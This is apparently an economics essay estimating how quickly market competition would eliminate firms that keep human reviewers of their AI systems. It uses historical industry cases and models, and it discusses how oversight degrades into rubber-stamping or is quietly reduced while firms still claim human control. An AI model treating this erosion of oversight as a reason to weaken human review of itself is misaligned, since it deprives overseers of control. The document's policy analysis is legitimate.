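In *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied how firms in twelve European countries responded to Chinese competition between 1996 and 2007. To separate the effect of this competition from other causes of industrial decline, they used the removal of quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Firms that faced more Chinese competition applied for more patents, bought more computers and became more productive. Jobs also moved towards technologically advanced firms, which were less likely to close. The changes within firms and the shifts between them were about equally large and together accounted for 14 percent of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007.

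The patent result has not held up well. Campbell and Mau (2021) re-examined the data and found that the link between Chinese imports and patents was not robust once they allowed for different trends across industries. Overall patenting in the data was falling, partly because recent applications take time to appear in the records. In the United States, Autor, Dorn and co-authors (2020) found that firms facing more Chinese competition produced fewer patents. The evidence that competition moved jobs away from less advanced firms does not depend on the patent result, but the claim that competition made surviving firms more inventive is doubtful.

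### Chinese imports and American factories

American manufacturers faced a far larger cost gap with Chinese competitors than Canadian manufacturers had faced in the earlier case. In the early 2000s, hourly pay in Chinese factories was less than a tenth of the American level. The gap in total costs was smaller, because Chinese producers did not save as much on materials, machines and shipping, but it was still large in industries that use a lot of labour.

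Before 2001, the United States charged China its normal low tariffs, but each year Congress could have restored much higher ones. A law passed in 2000 removed that threat. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, measured each industry's exposure by how far its tariffs would have risen, an average of about 33 percentage points. Legislators had set the higher rates in 1930, so they were not a response to the condition of these industries 70 years later. Employment fell more in industries where the threat had been greater. Employment in the European Union, where policy towards China did not change, showed no similar pattern.

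US manufacturing employment fell by 18 percent between March 2001 and March 2007, or about half a million jobs a year. Only part of this was due to China. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared local areas that specialised in different industries, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Economic censuses show that the number of manufacturing plants fell from about 351,000 in 2002 to 333,000 in 2007, a net loss of some 3,700 a year. Employment fell much faster, so the average plant shrank.

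Clothing shows how fast an industry can decline when the gap is very large and producers have little protection. American clothing manufacturers employed about 480,000 workers in 2000 and about 215,000 in 2007, a fall of 11 percent a year. Even at that rate, employment took about six years to halve.

Closures mattered more in the United States than in Canada. Asquith, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *U.S. Job Flows and the China Shock*, found that Chinese competition reduced employment mainly through establishments closing rather than shrinking. The factories that closed were not always the least efficient. Holmes and Stevens (2014) found that large American plants making standard goods, such as ordinary wooden furniture, suffered more than small workshops making custom pieces. The large plants had been more productive by the usual measures, but Chinese factories could make the same products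 for less.

### Compared with ordinary exit

| Episode | Measure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, industries with the deepest tariff cuts, 1988–96 | Jobs lost because of the cuts | 1.5 percent |
| Canada, industries with large tariff cuts, 1989–96 | Fall in the number of plants because of the cuts | 1.3 percent |
| Colombia, tariff cut from 60 to 20 percent | Rise in an average plant's chance of closing | 0.8 points |
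| US manufacturing, 2001–07 | Jobs lost, all causes | 3.2 percent |
| US manufacturing, 2002–07 | Fall in the number of plants, all causes | 1.1 percent |
| US clothing, 2000–07 | Jobs lost, all causes | 11 percent |

In ordinary times, 7 to 8 percent of manufacturing plants close each year in both Colombia and the United States, and new ones replace most of them. The Canadian and Colombian reforms therefore raised the normal closure rate by perhaps a tenth to a fifth. The reforms made foreign goods cheaper for everyone, so these figures reflect pressure on an entire domestic industry. A single firm with a cost disadvantage may lose customers faster, because nearby rivals can serve them without shipping costs or a foreign brand.

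Whether firms mostly exit, shrink or change how they work seems to depend on the size of the gap and on what they can do about it. Most Canadian plants could survive a 10-point tariff cut with fewer workers, and Indian firms could use better imported parts. American iron ore mines changed their work rules when they faced cheap Brazilian ore in the 1980s. But a clothing factory in North Carolina could not pay Chinese wages, and few changes in method would have closed the gap. A firm whose higher costs come from human oversight is more like the iron mines, since it can drop the oversight.

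## Industry histories: how long a cheaper way of producing takes to win

Plant censuses show that some producers are less efficient than others, but rarely why. In a few industries, the known reason is that some producers kept using an older method after a cheaper one appeared. The histories of these industries show how long the older method lasted and whether its users closed or changed methods.

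### Steel: minimills against integrated mills

An integrated steel mill smelts iron ore with coke in a blast furnace and turns the iron into steel in a second furnace. A minimill skips smelting and melts scrap in an electric furnace. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, followed American steel plants from 1963 to 2002, a period when minimills spread from specialty steels into ordinary products. The average minimill had about a quarter of the sales of an integrated mill.

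Minimills' TFP was 7.5 percent higher on average than that of integrated mills. The lead is about as large between mills that the same company owned in the same year, so it does not simply reflect better-run companies. Integrated mills sold more of the expensive products, so the lead looks only half as large without a correction for prices.

In 1977, minimills made 24 percent of the country's hot-rolled bar, a basic product used in construction. Their share rose to 40 percent in 1982, 68 percent in 1997 and 81 percent in 2002. The integrated mills' share fell from 76 to 19 percent in those 25 years, halving about every twelve and a half years. Integrated mills kept the market for sheet steel much longer, because sheet requires higher quality than early minimills could produce. In 1997, minimills made only about 15 percent of sheet steel.

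This pace can be compared with other evidence using the replicator equation, in which the growth rate of a producer's market share is A times its lead in productivity. Minimills' sales of bar grew about 10 log points a year faster than integrated mills' sales. If minimills were 7.5 percent more productive than integrated mills, A is about 1.4, and a producer 10 percent less productive than the industry average would lose about 14 percent of its share each year. Dosi and colleagues' results for ordinary manufacturers suggest a much slower loss. But integrated mills that specialised in bar were less productive than those that made sheet, so minimills' lead in bar was probably larger than 7.5 percent. If it was twice as large, A is about 0.7.

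An integrated mill cannot become a minimill, so the old method could decline only as plants closed or lost business. A steel company, however, could switch methods by closing an integrated mill and expanding a minimill, though plant records would show the closure as an exit. About 9 percent of companies owned both kinds of mill, and they produced 43 percent of the industry's output.

A third of the steel plants open in 1963 were still open in 2002, an average loss of 2.8 percent a year. A plant that made only sheet in 1963 was about 31 percentage points more likely to survive than one that made only bar. The estimate for integrated mills alone is similar but less certain, because there were only 78 of them.

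By 2002, the surviving integrated mills were on average as productive as minimills, so data from that year alone would not show the disadvantage that had helped close many other integrated mills. The TFP of integrated mills as a group had risen by 24 percent, but only about 9 percentage points of this came from improvement within plants. The rest came from closures, openings and shifts of business between plants.

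Foreign competition also grew, though more slowly in steel than in most of manufacturing. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that it could explain at most a third of the industry's productivity growth.

### Cotton: mills built the wrong way

Before the Industrial Revolution, women spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors developed machines that spun many threads at once. The historian Robert Allen estimates that even the first version of the spinning jenny tripled a worker's output.

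*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses government surveys of 340 French cotton mills in 1806 and 528 in the 1840s. The surveys show what happened to mills that used the new spinning machines badly. Every mill surveyed had machines, so the data cannot show how quickly machines replaced hand spinning.

In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By the 1840s the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Average output per worker rose by 82 log points, or a factor of 2.3. It rose by about 130 log points at the 10th percentile but only 34 at the 90th, so most of the gain came from the disappearance of very unproductive mills.

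At first, nobody knew how to design a cotton mill. Owners had to arrange the machines so that cotton moved smoothly from one to the next, carry power to every floor, and keep vibration from shaking the walls apart. Juhász and colleagues collected the dimensions of 59 mills. Those built before 1820 varied widely in height and shape, while later ones mostly had about three floors and similar proportions.

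An owner could not easily fix a badly designed building, so newcomers had an advantage. In 1806, mills less than about three years old were over 50% more productive than older ones, even after allowing for differences in machinery. By the 1840s, when good designs were widely known, newer mills no longer had this lead.

French paper makers and ironworks also adopted new technology in this period, but they could usually fit it into existing buildings. Productivity rose among both strong and weak producers, and more plants survived. The higher survival estimates in the table use only districts that started with a single plant, where a change of owner is less likely to be mistaken for a closure.

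| Industry | Period | Percent of plants surviving | Implied yearly closures, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | 1806–1840 | 5 to 13 | 6 to 8 |
| Paper | 1794–1840 | 12 to 25 | 3 to 5 |
| Metallurgy | 1811–1840 | 38 to 53 | 2 to 3 |

A survival rate of 5 percent over 34 years means that an average of about 8 percent of mills closed each year, roughly the ordinary rate in American manufacturing today. The mills that closed were much less productive than those that survived, and better-designed mills replaced them. Juhász and colleagues have only two surveys, so they cannot tell whether the weak mills closed steadily or in a few bad years.

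### Iron ore: new work rules in old mines

For almost a century, mines near the Great Lakes supplied nearby steel mills without foreign competition, because shipping ore from overseas cost too much. When steel production in Europe and the United States slumped in the early 1980s, Brazilian mines looked for new customers. According to an industry estimate, Brazilian ore delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20 percent more than local ore in the late 1970s, but a few years later it cost over 20 percent less.

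Schmitz (2005) studied how the American and Canadian mines responded. In Minnesota, where most American ore came from, output per hour had hardly changed during the 1970s, and it was no higher in 1982 than in 1980, although production had halved. By 1984 it was 55 percent above its 1980 level, and by 1987 it was 122 percent above. In Canada, TFP rose by nearly half between 1981 and 1988.

The mines achieved this mainly by changing their work rules. Machine operators had not been allowed to change a fuse or tighten a bolt, and had to wait for repair staff. The repair staff were divided into nearly 30 job categories, so a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter. The machine stood idle during these waits, while furnaces and trucks elsewhere in the mine kept burning fuel. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, calculated that for every five operators it allowed to maintain their own machines,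 it could do without two repair workers. Repair work at Minntac fell from at least half of the hours worked to about 28 percent.

Eight mines in Minnesota made iron ore pellets in 1980, and two of them later closed for years. Schmitz used an accounting formula like Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's to separate the effect of closures from that of improvement within mines. Closures never accounted for more than 7 percent of the productivity gain since 1980, while improvement within mines always accounted for at least 73 percent. New equipment cannot explain much of that improvement, because investment was unusually low.

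One of the closed mines, Reserve, reopened in 1990 without a union. Its output per hour later reached four times the 1980 level, compared with three times or less at the other mines. Reserve is an example of both closure and conversion, since the same mine reopened with different rules.

The mines matched the Brazilian price partly by changing work rules, but workers also accepted wage cuts and towns reduced their taxes on ore. The Robe River mine in Australia gives clearer evidence that the rules themselves mattered, because it was not in crisis when new owners abruptly abolished similar restrictions in 1986. Output per hour tripled within about five years.

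If the old rules wasted so much money, mining companies and workers could have dropped them decades earlier and shared the savings. Schmitz doubts that workers simply valued the idle time, because the rules left expensive machinery idle too. He suggests that the groups involved could not agree on how to divide the gains, or did not trust one another to keep an agreement. Once the mines were in danger of closing, they had much more to lose by refusing to change. In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2013) later built a formal model of how competition can lead a company and its union to abandon such rules.

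The large American railways changed much less. They faced more competition after deregulation in the 1980s but still had most of their restrictive work rules when Schmitz wrote. He infers that they had been under less pressure.

### Telephones: delay inside one company

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses the company's archives to examine why the change took so long.

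AT&T tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917 the switches had improved, and the company recommended them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. That figure overstates the cost advantage, because the company also had to buy and maintain the switches.

Besides connecting calls, operators also timed them for billing, helped customers who had the wrong number and handled emergencies. Replacing operators required new telephones, directories and billing methods, and sometimes new buildings. Customers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let them dial the start of the name.

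Even after these problems were solved, many exchanges had little to gain from automatic switches. A network of 45,000 telephones has more than a billion possible connections, so connecting calls by hand becomes harder as a city grows, but a few operators could easily handle a small town. Automatic switches therefore spread slowly. They served 32 percent of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and took another 38 years to reach the rest.

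AT&T did not have to fear that a cheaper rival would take most of its customers. By 1932 it served nearly 80 percent of American telephones, and regulators set its prices. So the case cannot show how long AT&T would have survived if it had kept its operators while competitors automated. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation does not explain AT&T's delay in automating, because limits on its return on capital gave it a reason to invest in equipment. It also made its own switches and could easily raise money. Some independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's system earlier, mostly in rural areas where it was hard to staff an exchange around the clock.

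### Entry, wider gaps and a shakeout

The cotton mills fit a general pattern that economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper proposed in 1982. They traced how many firms entered and left the market after 46 product innovations, such as electric shavers and windscreen wipers. An innovation first attracts new firms. Because nobody yet knows the best way to use it, the firms try different approaches and their productivity diverges. In the shakeout that follows, successful firms grow and others close, so the productivity gaps narrow and average productivity rises. The time this took varied widely between products.

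Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2021), in *Chaos Before Order*, looked for this sequence in 86 American manufacturing industries between 1997 and 2017. They had no direct measure of innovation, so they used the rate at which new plants opened. They estimated how an industry's productivity changed in the three two-year periods after a rise in that rate. The table shows the estimates for the 16 high-tech industries, in percentage points a year, for each percentage-point rise in the opening rate.

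| Time after the rise in entry | Growth of the TFP gap between plants | Growth of the industry's TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Next two-year period | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Second period | −4.6 | +0.6 |
| Third period | +1.2 | +0.8 |

If the interquartile productivity gap starts at 50 log points, one extra point of entry widens it to about 53 over the next two years, after which it narrows to about 48. The rise and fall in the gap and the initial drop in productivity growth are statistically significant, but the later gains in productivity growth are not. The gain in the second period is still significantly larger than in other industries.

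Cunningham and colleagues found little sign of the sequence outside high-tech. It was also weaker when they counted only new firms instead of all new plants. In that version, high-tech gaps still narrowed significantly in the second period, but the earlier widening could be due to chance. An earlier study by several of the same researchers covered the whole private sector in three-year periods and found a similar pattern in labour productivity, again strongest in high-tech.

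Individual industries fit the pattern only loosely. Many semiconductor plants opened in the early 1990s, and productivity gaps between plants widened most in 2001–2003. But productivity grew fastest in 1997–1999, before most of this widening. In computer manufacturing, changes in the gaps did not follow entry in any obvious way. Cunningham and colleagues call their results suggestive and think a proper test would need longer and more detailed records.

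The test is also weak evidence about exit, because it measures gaps and growth, not closures. The gaps would narrow if weak plants closed or if their managers copied better plants. A shakeout within four years of a rise in entry could therefore consist largely of weak plants adopting better methods rather than closing.

### What famous cases can show

Economists tend to write about replacements that were dramatic and complete. Minimills attracted attention because they took over a large industry, and retail chains because they displaced independent shops. Economists write less about cheaper methods that spread slightly and then stopped, so anyone generalizing from the famous cases would probably overestimate how often and how fast a better method wins. The AT&T case is biased the other way, since Feigenbaum and Gross chose it partly because automation there took so long.

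*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) uses a broader sample and estimates an average adoption lag of 42 years across many technologies and countries. That lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so it does not measure how soon users there gave up the old technology. The starting date also affects the length measured for a single case. AT&T's change took 59 years from its first dial telephones but 89 from Strowger's invention.

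Four cases are also too few to show how speed depends on the size of the cost advantage. The mines changed within about seven years when the price gap was over 20 percent, while AT&T took decades despite large labour savings. AT&T had to rebuild its exchanges one by one, but the mines could change their rules without rebuilding anything. A firm could stop paying for human oversight in the same way.

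The histories are still useful because they include larger and more lasting disadvantages than most plant data. In a typical census, part of a plant's measured productivity shortfall comes from reporting errors or a bad year, but a steel mill with the wrong kind of furnace had the same problem every year. Some French cotton mills produced less than an eighth as much per worker as the best.

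## How fast measured selection would eliminate firms that keep human oversight

Economists have measured how strongly markets select on productivity but not on oversight, so any estimate of how fast competition would eliminate firms that pay people to review their AI systems is an extrapolation. The simplest estimate rests on four assumptions, all open to doubt: oversight lowers a firm's TFP and does nothing else, customers pay nothing extra for it, the owner never gives it up, and American factories of recent decades are a fair guide to other firms today.

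### What oversight costs

*READY or Not* (2026) describes READY, a method for judging whether an AI system is reliable enough for a company to use. The method treats human review as an operating cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a READY comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one system needed humans to review 39.2 percent of its work, and the other needed 29.6 percent.

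Ledger, an invented company, uses AI to process insurance claims, and each review costs $2.50. In the table, the READY percentages stand for the share of claims that people check.

| | No review | 29.6 percent reviewed | 39.2 percent reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per claim if everything else costs $10 | $10.00 | $10.74 | $10.98 |
| Handicap, in log points | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Cost per claim if everything else costs $2 | $2.00 | $2.74 | $2.98 |
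| Handicap, in log points | 0 | 31 | 40 |

The reviewers do the same work for the same pay in both cases, but the handicap is more than four times as large in the second because AI has made the rest of the work cheaper. Review would make Ledger's costs ten times those of its rivals only if everything else cost 11 cents a claim.

Better AI may need less review, but the remaining review can become harder to do well. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a 2025 study by Bastani and Cachon, which shows that as AI grows more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people enough incentive to oversee it effectively. A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked less when they were told to expect fewer errors. When the instructions gave an error rate of 3 percent and the true rate was 30 percent,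 reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in all 40.

Skipping those checks saved 21 minutes per draft but added 135 minutes of work later, because an extra 0.225 defects per draft slipped through and each took 600 minutes to deal with. The experiment's instructions set the 600 minutes, so the result does not measure what review is worth to a real company. Checking saves time overall, and oversight is therefore an advantage, if a missed defect takes more than about 95 minutes to deal with.

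However, a firm counts only the damage it has to pay for. If customers or the public bear more than about five sixths of the 600 minutes, the firm's own loss is below 95 minutes and it saves money by skipping the check.

Review can also fail to improve the work. *READY or Not* cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In another study, 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote software felt confident but ran generic checks, so they missed defects that caused no visible failure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly used artificial checking tasks and are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. The handicap could therefore be negative for one firm and very large for another. The calculations below use 10 log points as a modest handicap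 and 69 log points, which means costs twice those of rivals, as a large one.

### How fast market share would shrink

Among American factories of mature firms outside high-tech, a productivity advantage of 10 log points went with about 1.3 percentage points more growth a year. If sales follow employment and the handicap never changes, the time a firm takes to fall to half its size relative to its rivals is:

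Years to halve = 69 ÷ growth lag in percentage points a year

A firm with a handicap of 10 log points grows 1.3 points a year more slowly than its rivals, so it takes 53 years (69 ÷ 1.3) to halve in size relative to them. A firm with costs twice as high as its rivals' grows 9 points a year more slowly and halves in relative size in under 8 years. The table repeats the calculation with the high-tech estimates by Decker and colleagues.

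| Plants of | Growth lag per 10 log points | Years to halve: 10 log points | 30 log points | 69 log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature firms outside high-tech, 2000s | 1.3 | 53 | 18 | 8 |
| Young high-tech firms, 1990s | 4.0 | 17 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Young high-tech firms, 2000s | 2.25 | 31 | 10 | 4 |
| Mature high-tech firms, 2000s | 0.75 | 92 | 31 | 13 |

A firm can follow the second or third row for at most five years, because "young" here means less than five years old. A high-tech firm with a handicap of 10 log points would take 82 years to halve if it spent five years at the young rate of the 2000s and then slowed to the mature rate.

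These growth figures already include closures, so adding a separate closure rate would count them twice. The figures also overstate the effect of closures, because a closure counts as growth of −200 percent although a firm can lose only 100 percent of its business. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a handicap of 10 log points adds about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of closing. Counted at −200 percent, these extra closures account for 1.2 of the 1.3 points of slower growth. If each closure counts as a loss of 100 percent, the yearly lag drops to about 0.7 points, and the time to halve rises from 53 years to about 100 for the modest handicap and from 8 to 14 for the large one. The correction is rough because the two estimates use different measures of productivity.

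The firm may also stop shrinking once it reaches a smaller size, as in the simplest model in Decker and colleagues' online appendix. In that model, the firm would never lose half its size unless its handicap were at least 23 log points.

### Closures and new firms

Foster and colleagues found that about 20 percent of plants making eleven products closed within five years. At that rate, half of any group of plants closes within 15.5 years. Among plants with the same demand, a physical productivity disadvantage of 26 log points raised the five-year chance of closing by 1.2 percentage points, which shortens the time for half to close by only one year, to 14.5 years.

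The earlier rough correction for permanent handicaps puts the effect at 2 percentage points for every 10 log points. With that correction, a permanent handicap of 10 log points gives a half-life of 14 years, and one of 69 log points gives a half-life of about 8 years.

Out of 100 firms with reviewers, 36 would close within ten years if oversight did not lower their productivity, and 39 would close if it put them 10 log points behind other firms. The number of firms with reviewers depends far more on whether the new firms that replace them also hire reviewers. If all of them do, the number stays at 100, and if none do, it falls to 64 without the productivity gap or 61 with it.

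Output changes hands more slowly than these counts suggest, since new plants in US manufacturing took a decade to reach 21 percent of it. A simple equation combines this turnover with the slower growth of firms that have reviewers:

Yearly fall in s = e × s + g × s × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of output from firms with reviewers, e is the rate at which new producers replace old ones (2.4 percent a year), and g is the growth lag. The last term includes 1 − s because firms with reviewers lose customers through their handicap only to rivals without reviewers. If every firm starts with reviewers and no new firm hires any, s falls to 50 percent after 29 years with no handicap, 26 years with a handicap of 10 log points, and 15 years with a handicap of 69 log points.

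Turnover is faster where firms are small. About 8.5 percent of EU enterprises close each year. At that rate, half of those with human reviewers would close within about 8 years even if oversight cost them nothing.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, cites research suggesting that start-ups built around AI have 25 percent fewer employees than other start-ups of the same age, flatter hierarchies, and smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers. If such a company sold as much as its peers, its labour productivity would be 29 log points higher. With labour at 40 percent of costs, its TFP would be about 12 log points higher, before accounting for any extra spending on AI. These companies have fewer people who could review their AI systems' decisions, but the figures don't show whether they review them.

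### A handicap that lasts or grows

Firms may also shrink faster if their productivity gap is permanent. Decker and colleagues estimate that only about 60 to 70% of a factory's TFP gap remains after a year. By the same method as for closures, a permanent gap therefore costs about four times as much in total as a typical one. If firms respond in proportion to the total cost, the 53 years fall to about 13.

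The history of steel is consistent with an even faster pace. At the rate integrated mills lost the bar market to minimills, a handicap of 10 log points would halve a firm's share in 5 to 10 years. But economists studied steel because the replacement was so thorough. For an ordinary industry, 13 to 100 years is a more reasonable range for a handicap of this size. The range is wide because the factory data contain little information about permanent differences.

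Oversight could also slow a firm's improvement. Suppose every change to an AI system has to wait for approval, and the firm falls another 10 log points behind its rivals each year. If it loses 1.3 points of growth for every 10 log points it is behind, its size relative to its rivals would halve in about 10 years instead of 53. If it fell another 30 log points behind each year, that would take 6 years.

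*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market-leading AI company that stops all research while its competitors continue. Its market share drops from 25 percent to almost nothing within three years. The speed of this decline comes from the model's equations rather than from data, and unlike the simulated company, a firm that keeps human reviewers continues its research. Even so, the simulation shows how quickly a leader could disappear in a market where products become obsolete within a few years.

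Nobody can reliably extend the factory estimates to a tenfold cost gap. The straight-line formula gives 2.3 years, but the best and worst plants in a typical American industry differ by a factor of two or three, so the data contain almost no tenfold gaps. For gaps this large, profit margins are a better guide than average growth rates.

A firm may survive for decades with a cost handicap smaller than its margin, but a larger one can close it in a year or two. If Ledger charges $11 a claim and reviews 39.2 percent of them, it earns 2 cents a claim rather than the dollar it would earn without review, and a patient owner could keep it running indefinitely. If all other costs then fall to $2 a claim and competition pushes the price down to $2.20, Ledger loses 78 cents on every claim. At a million claims a year, $1 million in reserves would last about 15 months.

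### How much AI has changed firms so far

A firm that limits its use of AI cannot fall behind by much more than the gain from using it, and for most firms that gain has been small. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same survey, gives 18 percent of firms around the start of that period, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, puts the share at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

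Older figures from this survey are lower, partly because the question has changed. It used to cover AI in producing goods or services, and since November 2025 it has covered AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate of AI use, 69 percent of firms, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Use was often light, with the executives themselves averaging 1.5 hours a week. The paper notes that published estimates vary by more than a factor of ten, probably because of differences in timing, wording and samples.

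Even with so many users, 89 percent of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. They expected it to raise sales per employee by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three, or by 2.25 percent in the United States. A firm that gave up the whole gain would be 1.4 log points behind. If that gap stayed the same, the firm would take about 380 years to shrink to half its size, or 240 years with the American figure. A firm that used AI but paid for reviewers would give up only part of the gain.

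These forecasts could soon look far too low. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before the new AI systems of 2026 appeared. Averages also hide the few firms that gain a great deal, which are the most likely to take customers from a cautious rival. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found little evidence of near-term job losses overall in their own executive survey, but labour was shifting within and between firms. If AI is strengthening selection, the shift between firms should grow.

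### Firms that drop the practice

A productivity handicap of 10 log points closes about 6 extra firms in every 1,000 each year. If more than 6 in every 1,000 firms dismiss their human reviewers each year, those dismissals remove more oversight than the extra closures do. If one in ten of the remaining firms does so each year, half will have dismissed their reviewers in under seven years, about as long as the iron ore mines took to transform their work rules.

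Many firms still have a lot of human oversight that they could remove. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Pan and co-authors' study of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields. People did most of the evaluation in 74 percent of the systems, and 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

A firm can also reduce human oversight without dismissing anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms of oversight. People can approve each decision, monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set its goals and check its overall results. Approving each decision gives the most control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when too many decisions arrive. People who monitor a system become less vigilant over time, and checking overall results reveals harm to individuals late. A firm under pressure might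 move from approving each decision to checking only overall results, while still telling customers that people oversee its AI.

*The AI Layoff Trap* explains why every firm in an industry might automate even if all of them would earn more by holding back. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it. Displaced workers replace 30 percent of their lost wages from other sources, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's own product. Each automated task then costs the industry $35 in sales. If there are ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its nine rivals lose the rest. It therefore gains from automating any task for which integrating the AI costs less than $66.50, whatever its rivals do. The ten firms together would earn most if they automated only the tasks for which integration costs less than $35.

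Adding competitors widens the gap between the two limits because each firm then bears less of the loss. A monopolist would bear all of it and stop at $35. Of the policies the paper considers, only a tax on automation makes competing firms stop at $35 too. In this example, the tax would be $31.50 a task.

A firm has the same incentive to replace reviewers as it does other workers if it can sell as much without them. But the model assumes that a task yields the same output whether a person or an AI does it, so it leaves out the main reason for paying a reviewer, which is to catch mistakes.

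### Gradual and sudden replacement

In the model by Imas and colleagues, people may leave a firm gradually, or firms run by people may disappear all at once. Each worker, human or AI, has skills at particular tasks and a separate ability to coordinate with others. Output per worker in a firm with m workers is:

Output per worker = L × e^(φm ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

L measures how well the firm's combined skills cover its tasks, c is its workers' average coordination, and φ is the gain from dividing up the work. In an example where φ is 1.75, a team of coders and writers has an L of 5 and a c of 0.75. It does best with six people, who produce 13.8 units each. Larger teams lose more to poor communication than they gain from specialising.

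In a model of sudden replacement, an AI agent is assumed to cost the same as the lowest wage people will accept. A firm of AI agents has an L of 4, which makes it less skilled than the human team, and only its coordination, c, improves. When c is 0.80, each agent produces 12.2 units and all twelve human specialists have jobs. When c reaches 0.86, each agent produces 14.1 units, about 2 percent more than a person, and no specialist has a job. Every firm without AI disappears because it cannot match the costs of firms without people.

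The example of gradual replacement starts with a firm that employs both people and AI agents. The agents coordinate slightly less well than the firm's human coordinators, and only the agents' task skills improve. As those skills rise from 3 to 3.3, the firm's number of specialists falls smoothly from 4.6 to zero. Replacement is gradual when people and AI produce more by working together, and sudden when firms that use only one or the other do better than mixed firms.

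"Sudden" here describes the change from one equilibrium to the next, not calendar time. In the model, a firm whose costs are even slightly too high cannot survive in the new equilibrium. At the rates measured in the factory data, a firm with a 2 percent disadvantage would take about 270 years to shrink by half. The model shows how a small technical improvement can change which kind of firm is cheapest, but the measured rates suggest that customers and workers may then move slowly.

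Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. They think AI systems still coordinate poorly, which would put the sudden case some way off. The gradual case is also closer to a firm with human oversight, which already employs both people and AI. Such a firm could lose its last reviewer without closing or losing a customer. Neither case includes an owner who keeps people in charge at a loss, because firms in the model employ people only when they are worth their wages.

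### Customers, insurers and the law

A firm's handicap is the extra cost of oversight minus whatever the oversight earns or saves. Ledger's reviewers add 98 cents to the $10 that a claim otherwise costs to handle. If reviewed claims attract fewer lawsuits and an insurer lowers Ledger's premium by 50 cents a claim, the handicap falls from 9 log points to 5. If customers will also pay 48 cents more for a reviewed claim, the handicap disappears. If a claim otherwise cost only $2, customers and insurers would have to cover an amount equal to almost half of all other costs, which is harder to imagine for routine work than for medical or legal decisions.

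Sometimes customers check the AI's output themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that companies selling AI chat services warn users about mistakes and recommend that they check important information. The businesses that buy the service then bear the cost of oversight, so competition between AI providers creates little direct pressure to cut it, but competition between those businesses still does.

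A law can remove this cost disadvantage by imposing the same cost on every competitor. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including the ability to override or reverse what a system does. If Ledger and all its rivals must spend the same 98 cents, the price of processing a claim rises and the industry may sell somewhat less, but competition no longer favours firms without reviewers.

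This works only if the law covers all competitors. When foreign firms can sell the same service without reviewers, the domestic industry resembles the Canadian industries that lost tariffs averaging 10 percentage points. Those industries lost 12 percent of their jobs in eight years, a pace that would halve employment in about 43 years. Customers of an online service might switch faster, because it has no shipping costs.

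Reviewers can also lose control even when a law keeps them in place. *READY or Not* warns that mandatory oversight may give false assurance if reviewers cannot do the checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers it impossible to approve every action of an AI agent that acts many times during a long task. A law preserves more human control over such an agent if it requires records that people can examine and a practical way to stop the agent.

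### How each side can answer these numbers

Supporters of Kulveit and colleagues' argument can accept that a fixed handicap of 10 log points would take decades to eliminate a firm. But they expect AI to do more and more of the work, and the Ledger example shows how this can increase the handicap from 9 points to 40 with the same review budget. They can also argue that the factory estimates come from industries in which nearly every producer still relied on human workers and managers, so rivals could not increase their productivity lead as fast as AI companies might.

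Firms can also drop human oversight without closing. If one in fifteen of the firms that still had it dropped it each year, about half of the oversight in an industry would be gone in ten years. In the United States, the link between a firm's productivity and its growth has been weaker since 2000. That would slow the loss of customers to cheaper rivals, but it would not stop managers from copying those rivals.

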